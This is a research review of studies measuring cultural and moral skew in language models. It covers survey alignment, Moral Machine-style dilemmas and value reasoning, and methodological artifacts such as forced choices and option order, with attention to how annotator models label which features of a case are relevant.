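In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared language models with countries on a map that political scientists draw from ten survey questions. They later extended the study to models from 2024. One axis of the map runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, at 0.24, and GPT-4 to Australia, at 0.86.

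All five OpenAI models leaned towards self-expression to a similar degree. They differed more in how secular they were. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average, while GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular. A tester who replaces an annotator model with its successor should therefore measure the skew again.

The prompts in this study told the model to answer as "an average human being" or something similar. This persona has no specified country, but an accurate answer would fall near the middle of the map. The models may have given their default answers instead, or they may have had a skewed picture of the average person. Atari and colleagues found signs of a skewed picture. When they asked GPT how an average person might complete "I am…", it mostly gave personal traits, as people in WEIRD societies do, and seldom family or social roles.

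The largest recent comparison suggests that asking which country is closest to a model can give a false impression, because some country will always be closest, even if the model is unlike all of them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 WVS respondents by converting their answers into scores on ten basic values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, security and self-direction. On this measure, the two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. Atari and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023, when GPT lay outside the human range on two of the main dimensions in their data.

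The next table shows how far some of the models were from the global human average. On the same scale, the average distance between humans was 0.527. Spread is how much a model's own answers varied.

| Model | Developer's country | Distance from human average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 1.505 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.974 | 0.150 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 0.945 | 0.147 |
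| DeepSeek Chat | China | 0.920 | 0.192 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 0.608 | 0.480 |
| Doubao 1.5 | China | 0.536 | 0.221 |
| Hunyuan 7B | China | 0.410 | 0.181 |

GPT-5 is closer to Kimi K2 and DeepSeek on this measure than to Claude Opus 4.6, the model that chose the moral themes for MORPH-1K. The table shows that the Chinese models are not all on one side of the American ones. It doesn't show that GPT-5 and Kimi K2 have the same values, because two models can be equally far from the average in different directions.

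These are not quite default answers, because Zhang and colleagues put their questions to each model in 625 scenarios that varied economic hardship, social norms, risk and hierarchy. The human respondents answered a survey without these scenarios. Some of the distance between models and people could therefore come from the scenarios, and a plain survey of the same models would show how much.

### A shifted average and a lost spread

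A model's answers can differ from a population's because they lean to one side or because they vary too little. A single score does not distinguish between these two faults.

Suppose a model divides its answers equally between the middle two of four options, giving (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). One group answers (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which has the same spread as the model's answers but is one step lower on the scale. Another group is polarized and answers (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). Its average is the same as the model's, although nobody in it chose an answer the model gives. The OpinionQA score is 0.67 in both comparisons.

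Loss of spread explains much of text-davinci-003's result. Santurkar and colleagues found that the model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, even on topics where people in the same party disagree. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. To test whether the model's answers were some group's most common ones, they sharpened each group's distribution until its most common answer dominated. Text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened views of liberals and moderates much better than their actual views, so it was giving these groups' most common answers without reflecting the disagreement within them.

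When Durmus and colleagues asked Anthropic's model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. Among people, 41% chose the economy in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

A model whose answers vary less than people's do can also appear to match the wrong population. Suppose 60% of population P and 90% of population Q think birth order is irrelevant to Robin's refusal. An annotator model learns from P's answers but always gives the majority view, "irrelevant". It scores 0.60 with P and 0.90 with Q. A tester looking only at these scores would conclude that the labels reflect Q's judgments, even though the model learned them from P. A model that always gives the same answer will score best with the population where the largest share of people give that answer.

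The remedy is to report the average and the spread separately. For two bell-shaped distributions on a single scale, a version of the Wasserstein distance separates them exactly:

W₂² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

Using the equivalent formula for ten dimensions, Zhang and colleagues found that about 92% of the squared distance between models and people came from the difference in averages. But in 11 of 21 representative models, answers also varied less than in any national population. Answers became more concentrated across successive models in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5. So the narrowness that OpinionQA found in 2023 persists, although the difference in averages now seems to be the larger problem.

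A population's answers vary because its members disagree, but a model's vary because of chance or because the prompt changed, so a wide spread in a model's answers isn't necessarily a good sign. Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the widest spread in the table above, which could mean that it reflects more of the range of human opinion or that its answers changed more with the scenario. To find out which, a tester can ask the same question repeatedly in the same words and check whether the model's answers divide roughly as people's do.

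Most invariance tests don't address this issue because they use an annotator model to assign one label to each feature. One label can't represent a population that is split 60 to 40, however well the model has learned that population's views. At a minimum, the tester should keep the percentage of people who gave each answer alongside the label.

### Where the skew comes from

A developer first trains a base model to predict text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to imitate example answers and to produce the kinds of answers raters prefer. Skew could enter at any of these stages.

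The best evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after post-training. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, did this with nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Using 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in each of seven countries had answered, they measured how much more closely each model's answers matched those of Americans than those of people elsewhere. Between the base version of Llama 2 and its chat version, this gap grew from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points relative to Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 relative to China. The base model's answers matched Nigerians' better than Americans' by 2.5 points, but the chat model's matched Americans' better by 3.5 points. The gap did not change significantly relative to Germany or Australia, and the other models followed similar patterns.

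These shifts are consistent but small. They are also relative, so they don't show whether the models moved towards Americans or away from everyone else. The OpinionQA scores suggest that the models may have moved away from everyone.

Post-training doesn't have to make a model less representative. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of feedback training in Anthropic's model and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions it matched. Perhaps most of the change happens early, or in the stage when a model imitates example answers. Zhang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of newer models. Post-training narrowed the answers and moved their average each time, but the direction depended on the developer's method. The average moved well off the direction of the human average in early Llama models and almost straight towards it in Qwen models.

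The people who rate models' answers are an obvious possible source of the skew. OpenAI reported that the raters for an early model were mostly young, college-educated, and white or Southeast Asian, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues note that this fits their finding that OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched educated people best and older people poorly, but they caution that the raters for OpenAI's commercial models might have been different. Human feedback doesn't always have this effect, since AI21's feedback-trained model matched much the same groups as the base models.

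Ryan and colleagues looked more directly at how raters' preferences might reach a model. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict which answers raters will prefer, then use its scores to train the chat model. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model behind a chat model called Starling score each of 181 countries as the answer. The reward model's ranking of countries was very close to Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). But the chat model's ranking stayed close to its base model's instead, probably because such questions seldom came up in post-training.

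If that explanation is right, a model's relevance labels for features that raters rarely see may come mostly from its pretraining text. Few raters, for example, will ever have compared answers about whether birth order affects who should house a parent. Hiring a more diverse group of raters would then do little to change these labels unless their tasks included such cases.

The raters are sometimes models themselves. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for three of the four main chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied, and all three still moved towards American opinions relative to those of Jordan, China and Nigeria. A skew can apparently pass from one model to another in this way, although the example answers used in post-training could also have caused the shift. This matters when a tester checks one annotator model's labels against another's, since both models may have learned from the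 same source.

The evidence on the language of training text is weaker. Durmus and colleagues think the mostly English training text of Anthropic's model is a likely cause of its skew. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, found that ten models reproduced a country's survey answers better when more of the web was in its main language. But the United States is so far ahead of the other 19 countries on both measures that it could account for much of the correlation. Their prompts also specified which country to answer for, so the result concerns how well models answer for a named country rather than how they answer by default. A better experiment would train otherwise identical models on text in different languages and give them the same survey.

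A model's answers can change with the language of the question without becoming more like those of that language's speakers. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers grouped by language more than by model. In GlobalOpinionQA, however, translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

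A model's opinions do reflect its developer's country to some extent. Instead of using survey questions, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in six languages. Then, in a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked how favourably the writer seemed to view the person. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models writing in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably.

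That comparison changes both the developer and the language. Buyl and colleagues separated the two and found that each made a difference, and that the differences between regions resembled those between the regions' main languages. American models also differed clearly from one another, especially on progressive values, and Chinese models made for the home market differed from those made for an international one. The data don't fully support the paper's title, however, because the study can't distinguish whether differences between a Chinese company's model and an American one come from the creators' views, government rules, or the Chinese text the model learned from.

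Newer work on Chinese models also gives reasons not to infer a model's skew from its country of origin. The five Chinese models that Sukiennik and colleagues tested reproduced American survey answers better than Chinese ones. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models, and some of the Chinese models openly criticized the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and described the violations as extensively documented. Someone building a test for a Chinese population therefore can't assume that a Chinese annotator model's labels will match that population's judgments, and would have to check them against labels from people in China.

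## From opinions to relevance: which features models count

A survey usually contains one version of each question, whereas a relevance label concerns the difference between two versions of a case. A model can therefore share a population's opinions and still give the wrong relevance labels for that population. Suppose 80% of a population say Robin was wrong to refuse when Robin is the eldest child, but only 50% say so when Robin is the middle child. A tester gives both versions to each of two models many times.

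| | "Wrong" if eldest | "Wrong" if middle | Effect of birth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| First model | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Second model | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The first model treats birth order as irrelevant, while the second responds to it exactly as the population does. But on a survey with only the eldest-child version, the first model would match the population perfectly and the second would seem to match it poorly.

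It seems that a real model, too, can agree with people's judgments more often than another model does, yet respond less like people when a dilemma changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* took dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule, then changed one feature at a time by spelling out the benefits, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a relative. It tested 22 models on the dilemmas and asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. GPT-4o mini agreed with the people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, an older open model, on only 35%. Yet when the benefits or the suffering became more prominent, OpenHermes's shifts across dilemmas correlated more closely with people's (0.52 and 0.61, against 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini). People's judgments shifted most when a relative replaced a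 stranger, by 12 percentage points on average, whereas most models' judgments shifted most when the benefits were explicit.

With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and most of the published correlations are lower. The ranking of models is therefore uncertain. The survey also treated its respondents as one group, so it can't show whose judgments of relevance a model's judgments match.

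### Which attributes decide who is spared

The largest body of human data on this question comes from the game in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which showed players a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups it should spare. Players from 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions. The groups varied in nine ways, including the characters' age, sex, social status and number, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

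Because the game varied these attributes at random, each one has a measurable effect on who is spared. For age, the effect is

effect = Pr(spared, if young) − Pr(spared, if elderly),

averaged over the combinations of all the other attributes. Worldwide it was 0.49, one of the three largest, along with the effects for sparing people over pets and more lives over fewer. An effect near zero means that players, taken together, treated the attribute as irrelevant.

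An effect is averaged across all players, so if half favoured women by 30 points and the other half favoured men by 30 points, the effect of sex would be zero, although every player considered it relevant. An effect also measures how much a feature influenced players' choices, not whether the feature is morally relevant. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. A tester who used that rule to label age irrelevant would fail a model for choosing as most players did.

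Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also favoured women and physically fit characters more strongly, and people over pets less strongly. Players in all three clusters gave similar weight to whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. The players were volunteers with internet access, so they may not represent their countries.

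These are mostly differences in how much weight players gave each feature. Players in nearly all countries favoured women, for example, but by different amounts. If a tester converted the effects into relevance labels, the choice of cut-off would therefore create or remove most of the disagreement between clusters. The game also provides no evidence about the kinship feature in Robin's case, because it never varied how the characters were related to the player.

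Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, adapted the game for 19 language models. They wrote 460 short dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented each with its options in both orders. This dataset, MultiTP, covers six of the attributes (species, sex, fitness, status, age and number) but not lawfulness. For each attribute they recorded the share of choices, p, that went the expected way, such as sparing the young, so here it is a p of 0.5 that indicates indifference. They then measured the distance between people and a model:

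misalignment = √Σ (p for people − p for the model)²,

where the sum runs over the six attributes. It ranges from 0 to √6, or about 2.45.

Only three models had misalignment scores below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. Even these were not especially close to people, since a score of 0.6 is equivalent to differing from the human figure by about 0.24 on every attribute. GPT-4o mini was furthest from people, largely because it tended to make the same choice every time. Across models, misalignment correlated most strongly with how they treated sex (0.87), followed by age and fitness. The worst-aligned models favoured women, the young and those of high status more strongly than people did.

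The misalignment score ignores direction, which is a serious weakness for relevance labels. If people spare women 60% of the time, a model that spares them 50% of the time gets the same score as one that spares them 70% of the time, although the first treats sex as irrelevant and the second gives it more weight than people do. A tester should therefore look at the six values of p separately.

Even a slight preference can produce a p close to 1. When two groups differ only in age, someone who thinks age matters very slightly can still choose the young every time. GPT-4o mini's extreme choices could therefore reflect small weights applied without exception. Some models answered readily about people and pets, or about numbers of lives, but avoided choosing by sex. Jin and colleagues reduced these refusals by supplying the beginning of an answer ("it should save…"). This was necessary for the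 comparison with human players, who also had to choose, but a refusal to choose by sex may be the clearest available sign that a model treats sex as irrelevant.

The results by language don't show a simple advantage for English. Llama 3.1 70B, the best-aligned model, had a misalignment of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. In most models, misalignment was not clearly related to a language's number of speakers. This isn't strong evidence against the skew that opinion surveys have found, because Jin and colleagues compared each language's answers with the choices of people in countries where it is spoken, rather than comparing one set of default answers with every country. But the results do show that how much a feature counts can change with the language of the prompt. Fitness made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 70B's choices in a group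 of languages including Hungarian and Kazakh, but it did in other languages.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) repeated the experiment on 75 newer or differently configured models, with all nine attributes. Larger models were closer to the worldwide human average, with the distance falling by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size. Models that reasoned at length before answering were closer still, especially the small ones. Some of this improvement is probably basic competence, since a tiny model that chose almost at random would have an effect near zero for every attribute and would therefore be far from the human average. Takemoto compared models only with the worldwide average, so the result doesn't show which populations the larger models approach.

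### Whose sense of right and wrong

Studies of verdicts cover more kinds of acts than runaway-car dilemmas do, but they bear less directly on relevance. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that works on any labelled dataset. The researchers took 300 everyday acts from Social Chemistry, a collection of judgments about social norms, favouring acts likely to divide opinion. They posted the acts on LabintheWild, where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. After judging the acts, volunteers could see how their answers compared with those of an AI system and of people like them. The study collected 11,294 ratings from 612 people, who also reported their backgrounds.

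Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each act, then correlated the averages with the dataset's original labels and with the answers of GPT-4 and Delphi, a model built to make moral judgments. The table gives results for some of the groups, defined by where people had lived longest.

| Group of countries | Ratings | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
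| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

GPT-4's answers also correlated more closely with those of White volunteers (0.70) than with those of Black volunteers (0.57), and more closely with those of native English speakers (0.71) than with those of others (0.64). The dataset's own labels followed a similar pattern. Its labellers were largely White, college-educated women from the United States, and Santy and colleagues think their backgrounds shaped the labels.

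The country figures are less reliable than they look, because Latin America has only 281 ratings for 300 acts. Its "average" for an act is usually one person's answer, while the average for English-speaking countries comes from about 28 answers. One person's answer is a noisy estimate of a group's view, and noise lowers correlations. Correcting for this, based on how well the raters in each group agreed with one another, raises Latin America's correlation with GPT-4 from 0.47 to about 0.8 and leaves the figure for English-speaking countries at about 0.75. The correction is crude with so little data, but it is large enough that noise could explain the whole gap.

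Even a perfect sample would not have shown which features volunteers thought were relevant. Women rated one of the 300 acts, "Telling a woman what to do", as worse than men did. To find out whether volunteers thought the woman's sex was relevant, Santy and colleagues would also have needed ratings of telling a man what to do. A tester could use their method on such pairs, where it would work just as well.

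### Which kinds of wrong count for more

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate the acts in 116 one-sentence vignettes from 0, "not at all wrong", to 4, "extremely wrong". A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the vignettes, which are based on moral foundations theory. Each describes an act that violates one moral foundation or only a social norm. In a loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In an authority vignette, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew.

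Models ranked the kinds of wrong in roughly the same order as Americans did. But on average they rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than Americans did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for breaches of loyalty, which OpenAI's models rated as particularly minor. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value. That would explain the low ratings when being disloyal means being honest, though not for every kind of disloyalty.

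Since each vignette isolates one kind of wrong, its rating is some evidence of relevance. A respondent who gives the joking employee a 0 doesn't think disloyalty counts against him at all, while a 1 means it counts a little. Kirgis published averages, and a model's average could be lower than people's either because it often gives 0 or because it consistently gives slightly lower ratings. The results are therefore better evidence of a skew in weights than in relevance labels.

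For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the American sample, which seems to contradict Takemoto. Both results could be right, because Takemoto included very small models, which had the most room to improve on choices such as people over pets, whereas Kirgis tested mostly large commercial ones. A model could improve on such choices and also come to give loyalty less weight.

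The results in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) are harder to reconcile. The researchers asked four models how far they agreed with general statements, such as that a soldier should obey orders he disagrees with because it is his duty. They compared the models' default answers with those of American liberals and conservatives who had volunteered for a 2009 study. On a six-point scale, the models agreed more than either group on every moral foundation.

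| Foundation | Models minus liberals | Models minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Taken at face value, these results mean the models give more weight to authority and purity than conservatives do, which is nearly the opposite of what Kirgis found. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suspect that the models may just tend to agree with statements. Subtracting the average gap in each column removes any uniform tendency to agree. After this correction, the models still lean towards purity and authority compared with liberals, but towards fairness and away from authority compared with conservatives. This places them between the two groups, which conflicts less with Kirgis, whose sample of ordinary Americans included both.

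The subtraction only partly solves the problem, because liberals already agreed strongly with the statements about harm and fairness, so the models could not agree much more. For relevance labels, the vignette study deserves more weight than the other study because its vignettes concern particular acts. Someone can reject a general duty to obey and still think a father's orders matter in a particular case.

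### Which considerations models mention

People often reveal what they consider relevant when they give reasons. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons given by ten models with those given by users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Their dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, each with a short explanation. They asked each model about each dilemma once for every human judgment of it, then extracted the values that people and models mentioned and grouped them into 60 kinds.

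Models and people shared nine of their ten most common values. But the top ten made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Models' verdicts differed more from people's on dilemmas where people disagreed more with one another. In the most divisive dilemmas, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points.

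A model that starts from autonomy may treat Robin's spare room mainly as Robin's to give or withhold, and overlook birth order. This risk is greater when a tester asks the model to list relevant features than when the tester names a feature and asks whether it matters, because a model may omit a feature that it would call relevant if asked.

The size of the gap should be discounted somewhat. Russo and colleagues compared a crowd of people with one model at a time, and a crowd will normally give a wider range of reasons than any of its members. But comparing one model with a crowd is appropriate for a test that uses a single annotator model, since that model's labels stand in for a whole population's. The categories themselves also depend partly on how models distinguish values, because one language model extracted the values and another named the groups before five people revised them. The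 people in the crowd were Reddit users, whose reasons may also be unusual.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares models' choices in dilemmas with the moral values of native speakers, who had judged the dilemmas in their own languages and completed questionnaires about their values. These values corresponded to the models' choices in only a few respects, which differed from language to language. Because people had annotated each language separately, poor translation of their answers can't explain this result.

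The Defining Issues Test is an old format, but it comes closest to a relevance label. A respondent reads a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug for his dying wife, and scores 12 considerations that might bear on it. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) reports that models' decisions on these dilemmas varied with the language, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes giving the test to a reasoning model in English and Chinese. A tester could give the same 12 considerations to people in several countries and compare the scores directly. However, the test can't show that a consideration missing from the list is relevant.

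### How far opinion skew carries over

A literature search found no study that asked language models and several human populations the same question about relevance for the same cases. The nearest is *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), which gave models the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire and compared their scores with published results from different societies. In part of that questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding what is right or wrong. But they rate them in general, not for particular cases, and Barrett and Saxe's work on intention shows how much relevance can depend on the type of case. Some later work has dropped the relevance wording altogether. In the questionnaire used in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), respondents rate how well each statement describes them.

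The table grades the studies by three properties that direct evidence would combine.

| Study | Changes one feature of a case | Asks whether something is relevant | Compares several populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* | Yes | No | No |
| Takemoto | Yes | No | No |
| *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* | No | In general terms | Yes |
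| Russo and colleagues | No | Indirectly, through reasons | No |
| Kirgis | No | No | No |
| Smith-Vaniz and colleagues | No | No | Two American groups |
| Santy and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

Any claim that annotator models supply WEIRD relevance labels is therefore an inference, mainly from the models' opinions. The inference has some support, because opinions and relevance labels come from the same model, trained on the same text and by the same raters, so a skew in one would probably affect the other. People's opinions and their sense of relevance are also connected. Awad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between countries' distance from the United States in the Moral Machine and their cultural distance from it on the World Values Survey.

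But 0.49 is only a moderate correlation. Even among people, the distance between two countries' opinions only roughly predicts how differently they weigh the features of a case. There is no reason to expect it to predict better for models, because their agreement with people's verdicts seems to be a poor predictor of which changes to a case alter their own verdicts. An opinion-alignment score is a good reason to check an annotator model's labels, but the tester can't use it to work out how many of them are wrong for the target population.

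The inference is also stronger for some features than for others. Skew is less of a concern in labels for the weather than in labels for loyalty and authority, along with kinship and birth order in Robin's case. Models give these features less weight than Americans do, and many populations probably give them even more weight than Americans do. Models don't ignore kinship, since most of the 22 models shifted when a relative replaced a stranger. They more likely give it too little weight, which produces a wrong relevance label if the weight falls below the tester's cut-off.

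A tester also shouldn't rely on a model to identify contested features. According to *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), models' scores for moral topics vary less between countries than survey answers do. Sexual and family matters were among the topics with the most disagreement in the surveys.

The study that would settle the question is feasible. Researchers could write 200 pairs of cases, each differing in one feature, and include some features that nobody should think relevant, such as the weather, to check for careless answers. They would ask people in several countries whether the difference should affect the verdict, and ask a range of models the same question in the same words, without naming any country. A separate group in each country would judge one version of each case, so researchers could compare what people say should matter with what affects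 their verdicts. If each person answered 20 of the relevance questions, 1,000 people per country would give 100 answers per feature, enough to estimate a percentage to within about ten percentage points.

The people and the models would also answer a standard set of World Values Survey questions. The researchers could then test whether a model whose opinions are closer to one country's than another's also gives relevance labels closer to the first country's. They should report the result for each feature, because an average over 200 pairs could hide disagreement about contested features if most of the features were uncontroversial, like the weather. If opinions predicted labels for the contested features, testers could use existing surveys to choose an annotator model. Otherwise, they would need to check even a model with a near-perfect opinion score against people's relevance labels.

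## Checking that a measured skew is not an artifact

A model can appear to share one population's judgments because of how researchers worded the questions, ordered the options or sampled the answers. Several researchers argue that this happens often enough to undermine much of the published work on models' values. Their objections apply equally to relevance labels, which testers usually collect in the same way, by asking an annotator model a question with a fixed set of answers.

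### Three assumptions behind survey comparisons

The broadest challenge comes from *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The study tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see whether a model's resemblance to a population survives changes of format (stability), whether resemblance on some topics predicts resemblance on others (extrapolation), and whether a prompt can make a model answer as people from a named country would (steerability).

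In a test of stability, each model answered 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Some runs reversed the order of the options, and others asked for an option's full text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 between countries. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that, so a researcher's trivial choice of format could matter as much as a typical difference between countries.

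Khan and colleagues also looked for values that models reveal indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting pairs, such as one individualist and one collectivist in tone, and the models rated them. The researchers varied the rating scale, the model's role, whether it compared two letters or rated each separately, and whether it had to give reasons. Across six cultural dimensions, these changes made a statistically significant difference in 14 of 24 tests. Asking for reasons had the largest effects, while ratings on power distance (how readily people accept inequalities of power) hardly changed.

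The change of role is weaker evidence than the others, because it depends on a debatable relevance label. Khan and colleagues assumed that a hiring manager, a career coach and a job applicant should rate the letters alike. But in the prompt they also told the hiring manager that the organization was "focused on improvement and progress", which is arguably a good reason to prefer a letter with a long-term outlook. The role made the most difference on the long-term orientation dimension.

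To test extrapolation, Khan and colleagues had models answer a 24-question survey on behalf of 65 countries. They grouped the countries using all six cultural dimensions, then regrouped them using only some. With very few dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of real people's answers, so the problem isn't specific to models. It is still a good reason not to assume that an annotator model that matches a population on birth order will also match it on kinship.

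To test steerability, researchers told models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. With an automatically optimized prompt, the ratio was 1.94. These ratios probably exaggerate how badly steering failed, because a country's answer summarizes many people, whereas a model picked one option at a time. A real person's answers would probably also be further from the national averages than those averages are from one another.

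Khan and colleagues accept that all three assumptions might hold in particular circumstances, and they don't conclude that such evaluations are worthless. But a tester who relies on one of the assumptions has to check that it holds.

### Forced choices and the order of the options

The most important part of Khan and colleagues' paper for relevance labels is a small case study. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that it valued lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it again favoured some countries. When they added "No preference" as a midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

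In this setting, answering "No preference" amounts to labeling nationality irrelevant. As with the self-driving car dilemmas, forcing a choice can make a slight tendency look like a real preference. A tester who did so would record nationality as relevant, even though the model answers "No preference" when that option is available.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, had already identified this problem in an online political quiz. The quiz asks how far respondents agree with 62 propositions, offers no neutral answer, and places respondents on left–right economic and libertarian–authoritarian social axes. Of 12 earlier studies that gave it to language models, ten forced the models to choose. When not forced to choose, even the most compliant of ten models gave an unusable answer about a quarter of the time, and four models never gave a usable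 one. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals. The quiz therefore excluded substantive answers, including the equivalent of "it depends".

Röttger and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write short opinion pieces on the same propositions. For about a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in the written one. No proposition showed the reverse change. The difference in format must have shifted the answers in a consistent direction, though the experiment doesn't show which format was closer to what users would see.

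The order of the options can make a model's answers falsely appear to match a population's. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from a US census survey and found that they tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. When the results were averaged over different orders, the base models' answers were divided almost evenly among the options, whatever the question.

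An annotator model that always picks option A will call birth order relevant whenever "relevant" comes first and irrelevant whenever it comes second, so its average over both orders is 50%. If 55% of population P and 80% of population Q call birth order relevant, the model's score, one minus the difference in shares, is 0.95 with P and 0.70 with Q. The model seems to share P's judgments, although its answers don't depend on the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in several surveys, where models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. This could partly explain why OpenAI's base model davinci matched every group in the OpinionQA table better than its more opinionated successor did.

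The main survey asks about matters such as sex and health insurance, which don't apply to a language model, so near-random answers are not very surprising. Post-trained models' answers also varied more from question to question than base models' did. The result is therefore a better reason to shuffle the answer options than to dismiss every match between a model and a population.

### Sampling and the choice of measure

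The way researchers collect answers can change the result, even when the questions are identical. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four small open models 143 World Values Survey questions. The models gave only a number in some runs and reasoned first in others. Libovický also either took the most probable word at each step or sampled words at random according to their probabilities. The table shows how much this mattered for Mistral when it reasoned first, using the average squared difference between answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

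| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| People in the United States and the United Kingdom | 0.009 |
| Mistral, sampled answers, and people in the United States | 0.022 |
| People in Germany and Iran | 0.069 |
| Mistral, most probable answers, and people in the United States | 0.188 |

With sampling, Mistral was about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to one another, but without sampling it was nearly three times as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians. Libovický found that this measure of distance needed about 100 sampled answers to settle, and that a comparison of whole distributions needed several hundred. Most earlier studies had used ten or fewer.

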